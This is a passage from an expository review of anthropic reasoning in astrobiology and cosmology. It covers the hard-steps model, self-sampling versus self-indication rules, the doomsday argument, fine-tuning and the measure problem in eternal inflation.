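If there are five steps and λ*T* is 0.01 for each, the chance that a planet completes them all is 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 120, or about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

Among planets that succeed, those that need more hard steps tend to finish later. The fraction that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. With one hard step, half of the successes come in the first half of the window, but with five steps only 1 in 32 do. For the same reason, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 32 times the chance of completing five steps. The gap before each step and the time left after the last one both average *T*/(*n* + 1). This holds even if one step is a million times harder than the others, so a long gap in the fossil record doesn't show which step was the hardest.

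The number of hard steps, *n*, is therefore roughly the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Carter at first expected Earth to stay habitable for another 4 or 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Climate models now suggest that complex life has 0.8 to 1.3 billion years left, and since 4.4 billion years have passed, that suggests three to six. This estimate is based on one planet, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that one analysis could not exclude as many as twelve.

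Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that intelligent life required four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimate how long each would take on average. They spread their prior for these times evenly over orders of magnitude. They divide the likelihood of the actual dates by the probability that all four transitions fit into Earth's habitable lifetime, because otherwise nobody would be here to date them. As the expected waiting times grow without limit, the corrected likelihood levels off at *n*!/*T*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of transitions and *T* is the habitable lifetime, instead of falling to zero. The dates can therefore be strong evidence against very fast transitions, but not against very slow ones. They conclude that the transitions probably take longer than Earth's lifetime on average, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. On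 what they consider reasonable priors, there is a substantial probability that fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁴ produces intelligent life. If an observable universe has 5 × 10²⁰ habitable planets, that would mean fewer than one civilisation per 2,000 observable universes.

The estimated rarity of civilisations depends on how long a waiting time the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justify allowing very long waiting times by noting that if a transition needs *N* yes-or-no elements to come together at once, its rate falls as 2^(−*N*). Eighty such elements would have about one chance in 10²⁴ of coming together on any one try. But a planet gets an immense number of tries, and natural selection can often assemble a structure piece by piece. Nobody knows *N* for any of the four transitions.

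### Waiting for oxygen

The case for rarity would fail if the delays had another explanation, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the delays occurred because the environment was not yet suitable. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reach such levels permanently until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen, but even they probably could not have survived before about 2.2 billion years ago. Each evolutionary step might have come fairly quickly once conditions allowed it.

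Those who believe in hard steps often point out that the usual candidates (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that easy steps can look unique too. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. Had they lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody could tell from their fossils that this had happened twice. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken all the available niches, or destroyed the conditions that made its own origin possible. Oxygen, for example, ended the chemistry that probably gave rise to life.

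This seriously weakens the argument from uniqueness. It does less to explain Carter's coincidence, because it leaves open why oxygen took about as long to build up as Earth stays habitable. If the build-up could have taken any length of time across ten orders of magnitude, the chance of it falling within a given factor of two is about 3%, which counts against the environmental account but doesn't refute it. Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might itself have needed luck, in which case there would be hard steps in geology instead of biology.

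A single sufficiently hard step would also make civilisations rare, so showing that only a lack of oxygen delayed complex cells and animals would not make civilisations common if life itself begins on one planet in 10³⁰. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language, much the same pair of steps that Carter first proposed, are intrinsically hard. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code itself specifies that machinery, so both must emerge together. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but Prokopenko and colleagues present it as a conjecture, and it does not yield a rate. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends hard steps partly because they give the simplest explanation of why we see no other civilisations. Anyone persuaded by that argument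 has already used this observation as evidence and should not update on it again later.

Observations of other planets could help to show which steps, if any, are hard. If the origin of life is hard, Mills and colleagues expect few Earth-like planets to show signs of life. If only photosynthesis is hard, many should have life but few should have oxygen. If no step is hard, oxygen should be common on the older planets.

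### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth within perhaps half a billion years of the planet's formation, which many people take as a sign that life starts easily. The difficulty is that nobody could have observed a start later than their own existence. Suppose that life starts at a rate λ per billion years, that it started on Earth at time *t*ₐ, and that the present is time *t*₀. The likelihood of *t*ₐ is then an exponential distribution cut off at the present:

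L(λ) = λe^(−λ*t*ₐ) ÷ (1 − e^(−λ*t*₀))

With *t*ₐ = 0.5 and *t*₀ = 4.5, the likelihood peaks at about 0.74, when λ is about 2. As λ shrinks towards zero, it levels off at 1/4.5, or about 0.22. The best-fitting fast rate therefore has a likelihood only 3.3 times that of even an extremely slow one. Someone who started out 90% confident that life almost never begins would still be about 73% confident.

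An analysis in 2002 found strong evidence that life starts easily, but Spiegel and Turner (2012), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, traced much of that strength to the choice of prior. If the prior for the rate at which life starts is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, an early start is compatible with life being very rare. They also allowed for the time observers take to evolve, which can remove the evidence entirely. If observers need at least 3.5 billion years after life begins, anyone alive 4.5 billion years after Earth formed must find that life began within the first billion. A start at 0.5 billion years is the midpoint of that range, so it doesn't favour fast rates.

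David Kipping's *An objective Bayesian analysis of life's early start and our late arrival* (2020) jointly estimates how quickly life starts and how quickly it then evolves intelligence. It gives odds of about 3 to 1 or better that life starts quickly, and of 3 to 2 that intelligence is slow to follow. Kipping's likelihood runs to the end of the habitable window, *T*, instead of to the present. In a simplified version with *T* = 10, the fast rate is favoured by a factor of about 7.

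Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that the two formulas are compatible. The version that stops at the present treats today's date as background knowledge, whereas Kipping's also uses it as evidence. Brewer and colleagues add a factor, 1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*), where *N* is the number of habitable planets, to account for the fact that anyone exists at all. It penalises only rates so low that life would probably have begun nowhere. None of these versions rules out life being very rare in a large world.

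### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, ask what fraction of possible sites we should expect to be occupied. Civilisations arise on empty sites at some rate and die out on occupied ones at another. When births and deaths balance, the occupied fraction is:

F = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If *r* is far below 1, almost every site is empty, and if it is far above 1, almost every site is full. If *r* could lie anywhere between 10⁻²⁰ and 10²⁰, with equal credence for each order of magnitude, there is only a 10% chance that F lies between 1% and 99%, and a 45% chance of each extreme. Kipping and Lewis set aside the crowded case because Earth spent most of its history without a civilisation and astronomers see no others. A search of a few thousand stars is then likely to succeed only if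 *r* falls in a narrow range just below 1.

The conclusion depends on the wide prior for *r* and on the balance between births and deaths. Kipping and Lewis think it unlikely that we live while the population is still growing, because expansion could fill a galaxy in under a billion years. They take more seriously the possibility that expanding civilisations have filled most regions, and that we necessarily arose in one they have not reached.

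A "nearly empty" universe could still contain many civilisations. At one civilisation per 10¹⁵ planets, the milder case in the last section, a search of our galaxy would almost certainly find nothing, but the observable universe would hold a great many. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that we will find neighbours, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody else exists.

### When life needs a large world

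Tomonori Totani (2020), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, calculates how large a universe would have to be for a very improbable origin of life to occur. On one common view, life began with a strand of RNA that could copy itself, which would probably have to be at least 40 to 100 units long. If units join at random, a typical planet can be expected to produce a suitable strand only if about 20 units are enough. Even the 10²² stars of the observable universe are too few to expect a suitable strand if 40 are needed. But Totani estimates that inflation probably made a universe with more than 10¹⁰⁰ Sun-like stars, which is enough for a working strand to form somewhere by chance. Inflation would produce that many stars, 10⁷⁸ times as many as we can observe, if it lasted about 60 e-folds beyond the minimum.

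Totani's calculation does not show that life began by random joining, and a faster chemical route would make life far more common. Finding even one example of life with a separate origin would be strong evidence for such a route, because random joining would almost never produce two origins close enough for life from one to find life from the other.

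## Choosing a rule for learning from one's own existence

In a large enough world, ordinary evidence seems unable to favour one theory over another. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, shows this with two theories about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. On one theory it is about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and on the other it is 3.1. Black holes emit matter at random, so there is a minute chance that one will emit a brain that seems to remember measuring 2.7 kelvin. With enough black holes, this happens somewhere even if the true temperature is 3.1. The probability that someone observes 2.7 kelvin is then 1 on both theories, so the fact that someone does can't favour either.

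The problem also arises without black holes, because equipment fails and people commit fraud. Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that if there are a billion inhabited planets, an error with a one-in-a-billion chance has probably happened on one of them. Insisting that observations are accurate doesn't help, because random processes would also produce rooms and instruments in every possible state.

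Yet cosmologists do learn from their measurements. Bostrom's solution is that our evidence includes the fact that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin, as well as the fact that someone does. If the temperature is really 3.1 kelvin, hardly anyone who measures it will get 2.7, and we are very unlikely to be among them. This reasoning is natural, but it requires a rule for getting from the number of observers who see something to the probability that we see it. Several rules would let us learn from the temperature measurement, but they lead to different conclusions about how many civilisations there are.

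### Four rules

Suppose a hypothesis implies that the reference class contains *N* observers, *n* of whom have exactly your evidence. If the hypothesis leaves these numbers to chance, you average over the possible outcomes.

| Rule | Likelihood of your evidence | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) | Average of *n*/*N*, counting 0 if there is nobody | The chance that a random observer has your evidence |
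| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | Proportional to the average of *n* | The expected number of observers with your evidence |
| Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) | P(*n* ≥ 1), where *n* counts people with all your memories | The chance that someone with your memories exists |
| Full indexical conditioning (FIC) | P(you exist) × P(a random draw picks you, given that you exist) | The chance that you exist and are the one drawn |

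In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković explain that SSA's phrase "as if one were a random sample" is shorthand for a set of recommended credences. SSA doesn't imply that a random process actually distributed observers.

Strictly, SIA is only an adjustment to the prior. It multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the number of observers in the reference class, so that P(*N* = *k* | I exist) is proportional to *k* × P(*N* = *k*). People who accept SIA nearly always apply SSA as well, and they usually call the combination SIA too. Neal shows that the reference class then drops out, as long as it includes everyone who could have had your evidence, because *N* × *n*/*N* = *n*, where *n* is the number of observers with your evidence.

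Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains the difference between SSA and SIA by what would have happened if you had not had your evidence. Under SSA, the draw would have picked a different observer, whereas under SIA the observer with your evidence would never have existed.

Neal proposed FNC as a replacement for both. You condition on everything you remember, including details that seem irrelevant, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". If each of a world's *N* observers has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the likelihood is about ε*N*, so the results match those of SIA. They stop matching once the world is so big that it probably contains copies of you. Neal estimates that the universe would have to be larger than the observable part by a factor of roughly 10^(3 × 10¹⁰), which is about the number of possible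 sets of memories if each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores a single bit.

Neal mentioned FIC in passing, and Brewer and colleagues developed it in 2026. It multiplies the FNC likelihood by an SSA likelihood. If there are *M* observers, the first is about ε*M* and the second is 1/*M*, so the product is about ε whenever anyone exists. FIC therefore reduces to the probability that there is at least one observer when we ask how common observers are.

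### Crowded and Sparse

We can divide space into regions, each perhaps the size of the reachable universe. On average, one civilisation arises per region under the hypothesis *Crowded*, and one per million regions under *Sparse*. The two hypotheses have equal priors, and all civilisations have the same number of people. Civilisations arise independently, so the chance of finding none where we expect *m* is e^(−*m*).

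If the world is a single region, the chance that anyone exists is 1 − e^(−1), or 63.2%, on Crowded and about one in a million on Sparse. Under SSA, one's existence therefore favours Crowded by 632,000 to 1. Under SIA, the ratio is a million to 1, because SIA compares the expected numbers of civilisations, which are 1 and 10⁻⁶. The ratios differ because a region sometimes produces several civilisations on Crowded, and SIA gives those cases extra weight.

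If the world instead has 10¹² regions, Crowded predicts a trillion civilisations and Sparse a million, so somebody is practically certain to exist on either hypothesis. Under SSA, one's own existence then favours neither hypothesis, but under SIA it still favours Crowded by a million to 1.

| Size of the world | SSA and FIC | SIA | FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 632,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
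| A million regions | 1.6 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 10¹² regions | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Finite, but with copies of you all but certain on both | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

So under SSA, our existence stops being evidence for other civilisations nearby if the world is large, while under SIA it remains evidence. SSA gives the same answer as Bostrom's earlier conclusion about *Common* and *Rare*, that we learn nothing from existing if the universe is big enough.

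The difference matters most to someone who starts out sceptical of Crowded. Suppose its prior is only 1% and the world has 10¹² regions. The chance of at least one other civilisation in our own region is 63% if Crowded is true and negligible if Sparse is true. Under SSA, the overall chance is then about 0.6%. Under SIA, Crowded becomes almost certain, so the overall chance is about 63%. Two people who agree on all the astronomy and biology can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of this chance.

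### Doomsday

The best argument for SSA is that it solves Bostrom's problem without inferring too much from one's own existence. Almost everyone who measures the background temperature gets the right answer, so a random observer probably does too. And if somebody was going to exist on either hypothesis, it seems fair that finding that one exists should not settle which is true.

However, the same rule leads to the *doomsday argument*, which Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. In an example from Bostrom and Ćirković, you are roughly the 70 billionth human, and you initially think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under SSA with humans as the reference class, the chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. That favours the smaller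 total by 1,000 to 1, so you should be 99.9% sure that most humans who will ever live have already been born or soon will be.

Under SIA this update disappears. You first multiply your credence in each total by that total, which favours 200 trillion by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours 200 billion by 1,000 to 1, which returns you to even odds. The cancellation is exact for any two totals, because if one is *k* times the other, the two factors are *k* and 1/*k*. Bostrom and Ćirković credit Dennis Dieks with the idea and Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the cancellation is exact. FNC gives the same result more directly, because the chance that someone exists with rank 70 billion and all your other memories is the same however many people are born afterwards.

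Neal thinks the doomsday argument is absurd and gives other cases where the same logic goes wrong. In one, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you will be the last human to die because you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the Earth from the impact. By doomsday reasoning, you should suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated how many people lived before you. In another, you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people, the highest in the world, and can't tell whether the world has a few million people or a few billion. Reasoning from your "altitude rank", you would favour the few million by a factor of a thousand.

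Brewer and colleagues, whose FIC likelihood also contains the factor 1/*N*, accept these inferences. They argue that every statistical model has some possible data that would mislead anyone who saw them, and that this is tolerable because such data are rare. The last human would also know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the factor would hardly matter. This is a fair answer about South Georgia, but it is less reassuring about doomsday itself, where we have little other information and a factor of 1,000 can easily determine the conclusion.

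Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and instead avoid the doomsday conclusion by changing the reference class. They hold that you know both which observer you are and which moment of that observer's life this is, and that your reference class may differ from one moment to the next. On this view, the doomsday argument depends on assumptions that one can reject. But the rule then gives no definite answer until someone chooses a class, and Neal objects that this choice doesn't express any belief about the world. He shows how much the choice matters by counting intellectual communities instead of people. Modern communications have joined the world into one community, whereas there were many in the past and would be many again after a collapse. If you treat your community as a random draw, a future with few further communities becomes more likely, and in that future civilisation survives and spreads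 across the galaxy.

In a large world with many intelligent species, the doomsday argument is about civilisations in general. If you don't know how long such species usually last, your low birth rank is evidence that most of them are short-lived. If you already know, you learn nothing new about humanity from your low birth rank, because SSA also makes it more likely that you belong to a populous species, which cancels the effect of the low rank.

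### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA has more in its favour than that it defeats the doomsday argument. Neal imagines that you are recruited for an experiment in which any number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Being recruited is clearly evidence of a large experiment, and it makes 20 subjects twenty times as probable as one. SIA extends this reasoning to existence, and the argument depends on whether that extension is legitimate. An experimenter recruits from people who would exist anyway, and it is far from obvious that observers are similarly drawn from a pool of possible people.

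Neal has a second argument, which does not rely on the pool. Two people with the same information should reach the same conclusion. We can imagine a companion in each of the 10¹² regions who exists whether or not a civilisation arises there. The companion in our region sees that a civilisation has arisen, which had a 63.2% chance on Crowded and a one-in-a-million chance on Sparse. The companion concludes by ordinary reasoning that Crowded is 632,000 times as likely as Sparse. We roughly agree under SIA, but under SSA with only civilisations in the reference class we stay at even odds, and so disagree with a companion who has the same information.

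A defender of SSA can restore agreement by adding the companions to the reference class. If each companion and each civilisation counts as one observer, civilisations make up half of all observers on Crowded and one in a million on Sparse, so finding that we are a civilisation favours Crowded by about 500,000 to 1. But our conclusion about civilisations then depends on whether the companions exist and how many there are, which ought to be irrelevant.

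Bostrom argues against SIA with a thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that seem equally likely. The first implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times as likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, which Bostrom and Ćirković regard as close to a refutation of SIA.

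The physicist Ken Olum accepts the conclusion but suggests that a theory's prior should perhaps be lower in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts, which would cancel the effect. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also give a second version, in which both theories predict equally vast universes but one predicts a trillion times the density of observers. The philosopher bets 10,000 dollars to 1,000 on the denser theory and loses when an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error favours the other. Having started with trillion-to-one odds, the philosopher still gives the other theory only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and willingly bets again.

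The second version has the same structure as Crowded and Sparse in a world of 10¹² regions, so anyone who finds the philosopher ridiculous should be equally suspicious of the million to 1. Neal argues that the two versions deserve different verdicts. When the theories differ about density, companions who use ordinary reasoning agree with the philosopher. When they differ about the size of the universe, companions provide no such support, and Neal thinks we have no good basis for setting the priors. This seems right, and it means that SIA is better supported as a reason to think that neighbours are common than as a reason to think that the universe is big. Neal also notes that the density of civilisations has an upper limit, because if they were too common, one would probably have reached us by now.

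Brewer and colleagues give another reason for unease about FNC. Let θ be the chance that life arises at a suitable site, with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The FNC likelihood is proportional to θ, which cancels this prior and makes θ equally likely to lie anywhere from just above 0 to 1. Under FNC, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing of astronomy, therefore becomes 99.9% sure that life arises at more than one suitable site in a thousand. Under FIC, she learns only that the chance of an observer arising is not much below 1 divided by the number of sites. FIC avoids the presumptuous conclusion only by bringing back the doomsday factor.

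SIA also favours infinite worlds. The earlier illustration gave a 55% probability to an infinite universe and 45% to various finite ones. An infinite universe has infinitely many times as many observers as a finite one, so SIA raises the 55% to 100%. FNC also favours larger worlds extremely strongly, but only up to the size at which someone with your memories is certain to exist.

FNC has a problem with infinite universes. If the universe is infinite and everything possible happens, someone with your memories exists whatever else is true, so nothing you remember can count for or against any theory, which is Bostrom's original problem. Neal admits this and recommends ignoring infinity for now, as people do in everyday life, but that is hard to do when the question is how to reason in a world that may well be infinite. SSA also has difficulties with infinity, because a fraction of infinitely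 many observers is undefined until one decides how to count them.

### Whether the reference class matters

Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. If this were true, the main objection to SSA would no longer apply.

Their argument uses populations of countries. Alice knows that she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live anywhere. If she treats herself as a random draw from Wales and the United States, the likelihood of her evidence is the Welsh share of the two populations combined. Starting with every share equally likely, she goes from 50% to 75% confident that Wales is the larger country. (She is wrong, but she has very little to go on.) If she draws herself from the United Kingdom and North America instead, the likelihood changes to the Welsh share of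 that larger group. It looks like a different answer, but one can write the new share as a product:

Welsh share of the whole = (British share of the whole) × (Welsh share of Britain)

Anything Alice learns about the Welsh share of Britain comes from the last factor, and enlarging the reference class only adds factors before it. On this view, the reference class seems to matter only because people write their unknowns as population sizes instead of proportions.

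The argument works if the extra factors are independent of whatever one wants to know, but in the doomsday case they aren't. Suppose the total number of humans is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and there are also 10²⁰ observers of other species, whose number doesn't depend on what happens to us. If the reference class is humans, your birth rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. If the class is all observers, the likelihoods are 1 ÷ (10²⁰ + 2 × 10¹¹) and 1 ÷ (10²⁰ + 2 × 10¹⁴), which differ by about two parts in a million, so the doomsday update almost disappears.

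This is because the second likelihood is the human share of all observers multiplied by your share of humanity. If humanity has a long future, your share of humanity is a thousand times smaller, but humanity's share of all observers is a thousand times larger, so the two changes cancel. Brewer and colleagues accept that unknowns are often linked in this way. They also treat *Homo sapiens* as a large enough class for asking how many humans there will be, so the counterexample meets their own condition. They present their reasons as intuitive and leave the formal theory for later work. As it stands, the claim holds for many questions but fails whenever the hypotheses being compared also change the makeup of the larger class.

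### Is typicality an assumption or a finding?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the idea of a random draw. Suppose that one theory predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and another predicts none. Jupiter is huge, so if it has inhabitants, they probably far outnumber us. In Neal's version, with 10¹² humans and 10¹⁶ Jovians, SSA counts our being human as evidence against Jovians by about 10,000 to 1. Hartle and Srednicki think it absurd to learn about Jupiter this way without looking at it. They use the term *selection fallacy* for the mistake of calculating as though some process had picked us at random when we have no evidence of one. They add that if noticing one's own humanity were a random draw, two human authors would have to count it twice.

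Hartle and Srednicki hold that the right likelihood is the probability that our data occur at least once. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, with a chance *p* that observers exist in any one cycle. If *R* cycles are red, the probability that someone sees red is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, all red on one theory and only 10 red on the other. If *p* is one in a billion, seeing red favours the all-red theory by 100 to 1. If *p* is 0.9, someone is practically certain to see red on either theory, so seeing red favours neither. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result, and they allow people to prefer theories on which we are typical only as an explicit choice of prior.

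In *Typicality Defended* (2007), the physicist Don Page replies that the likelihoods of all the possible observations should add up to 1. In the last example, seeing red and seeing blue each have a likelihood of about 1 on the theory with 10 red cycles, so they add up to 2. Once the likelihoods add up to 1, theories on which our observations are typical do better, although Page agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because we are atypical on it. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) raises a more practical objection. If we record a result only as "at least one laboratory got this", building a second laboratory makes both experiments less conclusive, and with enough laboratories no experiment could rule anything out.

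Hartle and Srednicki have a partial answer to this, because they count everything humanity knows as data, including which laboratory got the result. Data that detailed are unlikely to occur twice unless the universe is enormous. But this makes their rule very close to FNC. With 10¹² regions, it favours Crowded over Sparse by a million to 1, because a civilisation with exactly our records is a million times as likely to arise somewhere if Crowded is true. So giving up typicality doesn't leave one neutral about neighbours.

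*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends typicality by experiment. Anyone can compare their own personal data with the world's population and find that they are fairly ordinary. This shows that most people are typical humans, but it can't show that humans are typical observers, which the argument about Jupiter requires. For that step, *Apocalypse Now?* relies on a thought experiment. Assuming that we are *not* typical is no safer. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) points out that in the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, someone who assumes that we come unusually late among humans still gets a prediction of the total number of humans, though a different one.

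A sensible middle course is to treat typicality as part of the hypothesis under test. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) argues that scientists must assume they are representative of something to learn from any data, but that this assumption can turn out to be false. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) pairs theories with assumptions about how typical we are and compares how well each pair predicts our data. The best pair is sometimes one in which we are atypical. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that several pairs can make the same prediction, in which case we can't tell from the data which assumption to drop.

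### Fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse

Several constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow ranges that allow life, which physicists call *fine-tuning*. Many people take this as evidence for many universes with different constants, since some of them would then be bound to allow life.

The philosopher Ian Hacking compared this to the mistake of someone who walks into a room, sees two dice land on double six, and concludes that people must have been rolling them for a long time, even though earlier rolls have no effect on this one. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, makes the same objection to every kind of multiverse, on the grounds that our evidence is that *this* universe allows life, and the existence of other universes doesn't make that more probable.

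Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, answers that it matters how we came to observe this universe. Someone who walks in at a random moment would have seen the dice whatever they showed. But if the doors opened only after a double six, getting in at all would be evidence of many rolls. Our position is more like the second case, since nobody observes a universe without life.

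Suppose that each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of allowing life, and compare a single universe with 10,000 of them.

| Reading of the evidence | One universe | 10,000 universes | Ratio in favour of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| This particular universe allows life (Hacking and White) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 to 1 |
| SSA: there are observers at all | 0.001 | 0.99995 | 1,000 to 1 |
| SIA: expected number of universes with life | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 to 1 |

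Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, find that fine-tuned life supports a multiverse under all the leading rules for self-locating evidence. They also prove two theorems showing that, in a suitably idealised setting, any rule that meets a few reasonable conditions gives the same result. To disagree, Hacking and White would have to reject one of those conditions. But even if fine-tuning is a reason to believe in more than one universe, how many more depends on the rule. Whether there are 10,000 universes or 10 million, there are almost certainly observers, so under SSA the evidence does not help decide between them, while under SIA it still favours the larger number by 1,000 to 1.

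*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes two further limits on the argument. The argument works only if we treat the existence of life as evidence, and someone who takes life as given from the start will see nothing to explain. It also supports any hypothesis with enough trials, so it doesn't favour Everett's branches over, say, a great many inflating regions.

### A checklist

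Every rule has serious drawbacks, so anyone who draws conclusions from their own existence should set out their reasoning in enough detail for others to repeat it.

1. **Name the rule.** Many arguments use SSA without mentioning it, often through a phrase such as "we should expect to be typical". An argument that multiplies by the number of observers is using SIA.

2. **Name the reference class and what it counts.** Under SSA and FIC, check whether a broader class changes the answer. Brewer and colleagues also argue that one should count individuals, not civilisations. The fact that we orbit a star like the Sun and not a red dwarf, for instance, might show only that planets of Sun-like stars have larger populations, not that they have more civilisations.

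3. **State the evidence, and use all of it once.** There are about 10²¹ bacteria on Earth for every human, so weighting by the number of observers seems to make it vastly more likely that bacteria are intelligent. Neal points out that the effect disappears as soon as one adds that one is a human and not a bacterium. Forgetting one's birth rank after applying SIA is the same mistake.

4. **Rerun the calculation under the rival rule.** If the answer barely moves, the choice of rule can be left to philosophers. If it moves a lot, give both results. In the world of 10¹² regions, someone with equal confidence in SSA and SIA could reasonably average 50% and nearly 100%, and be about 75% confident in Crowded. Where the point is to decide what to do, anthropic decision theory offers a way to proceed without first settling these probabilities.

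## Counting observers in an infinite universe

If there are infinitely many observers, the fraction that the self-sampling assumption requires is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined until someone chooses an order in which to count them.

The physicist Alan Guth illustrates the difficulty with whole numbers in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. In the usual order, about half of the numbers counted so far are odd. But one can also list two odd numbers for every even one: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on. Every whole number still appears exactly once, because neither kind runs out, but now about two-thirds of the numbers counted so far are odd.

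The same thing happens with civilisations. Suppose inflation is eternal and the number of new pockets of ordinary space doubles at every tick of a clock, as in a toy model from *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*. In each pocket, one civilisation arises immediately and another arises ten ticks later. If we count everything that has happened by a given tick, there are about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, early civilisations for every late one, because only about one pocket in 1,024 is at least ten ticks old. If we instead take the pockets one at a time and count each one's whole history, exactly half of the civilisations are early. Both methods eventually count every civilisation, and neither is mistaken.

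Guth notes that relativity gives pockets no unique order of formation, so counting them in the order they form gives different answers with different clocks.

Cosmologists call the lack of an agreed counting rule the *measure problem*. It affects ordinary probabilities too. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) point out in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* that in an eternally inflating universe infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so it is unclear why winning is unlikely. The choice of counting rule also affects whether a theory matches observations. Tomberg and Dimopoulos studied a popular family of inflation models that produce small black holes in the early universe. These models predict a much lumpier universe than astronomers see if we weight regions by volume, but they may match observations if we don't.

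### Three cutoffs

The usual approach is to count only events in a finite part of spacetime. The relative probability of two events is then the ratio of the number of times each happens there. In some versions, that part grows without limit, and the relative probability is the value the ratio approaches.

The *proper time* cutoff starts a set of clocks on some initial surface and keeps everything that happens before they show a chosen time. The *scale factor* cutoff instead measures time in e-folds of expansion. The *causal patch* cutoff follows one path through spacetime to its end and keeps only the events from which a signal could reach that endpoint. This last cutoff comes from black hole physics. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, in *Eternal inflation*, argue that an observer cannot assign a definite geometry to anything beyond their own horizon.

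| Cutoff | Weight of later civilisations in a pocket | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Falls by a factor of about e^(10³⁷) every second | Contradicted by observation |
| Scale factor | Falls by a factor of 8 each time distances double | Still in use, but hard to define inside galaxies, where space isn't expanding |
| Causal patch | Falls as expansion carries matter out of the patch | Still in use, and roughly predicts the density of dark energy |

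The factor of 8 comes from the growth of the whole multiverse. Bousso and colleagues show that under the scale factor cutoff, the number of events of every kind grows roughly as e^(3*t*), where *t* is the number of e-folds. An event that can happen only after distances in its pocket have doubled once more is therefore 2³ = 8 times rarer.

If dark energy stays constant, distances will double in about 11 billion years, so a civilisation arising then counts for an eighth as much as one arising now. A civilisation arising a trillion years from now counts for about 10⁻⁷⁵ as much. The causal patch gives a similar result, since almost all matter will have left the patch by then. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years. If their planets can produce civilisations, humanity may be extremely early in a count that weights all civilisations equally, but quite typical under either of these cutoffs.

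### The youngness paradox

The proper time cutoff favours young pockets extremely strongly, because nearly all the pockets that exist at any given proper time have only just formed. Guth assumes that the inflating volume grows by a factor of e roughly every 10⁻³⁷ seconds. New pockets form in proportion to this volume, so their number grows by a factor of e^(10³⁷) every second, which is a 1 followed by about 4 × 10³⁶ zeros.

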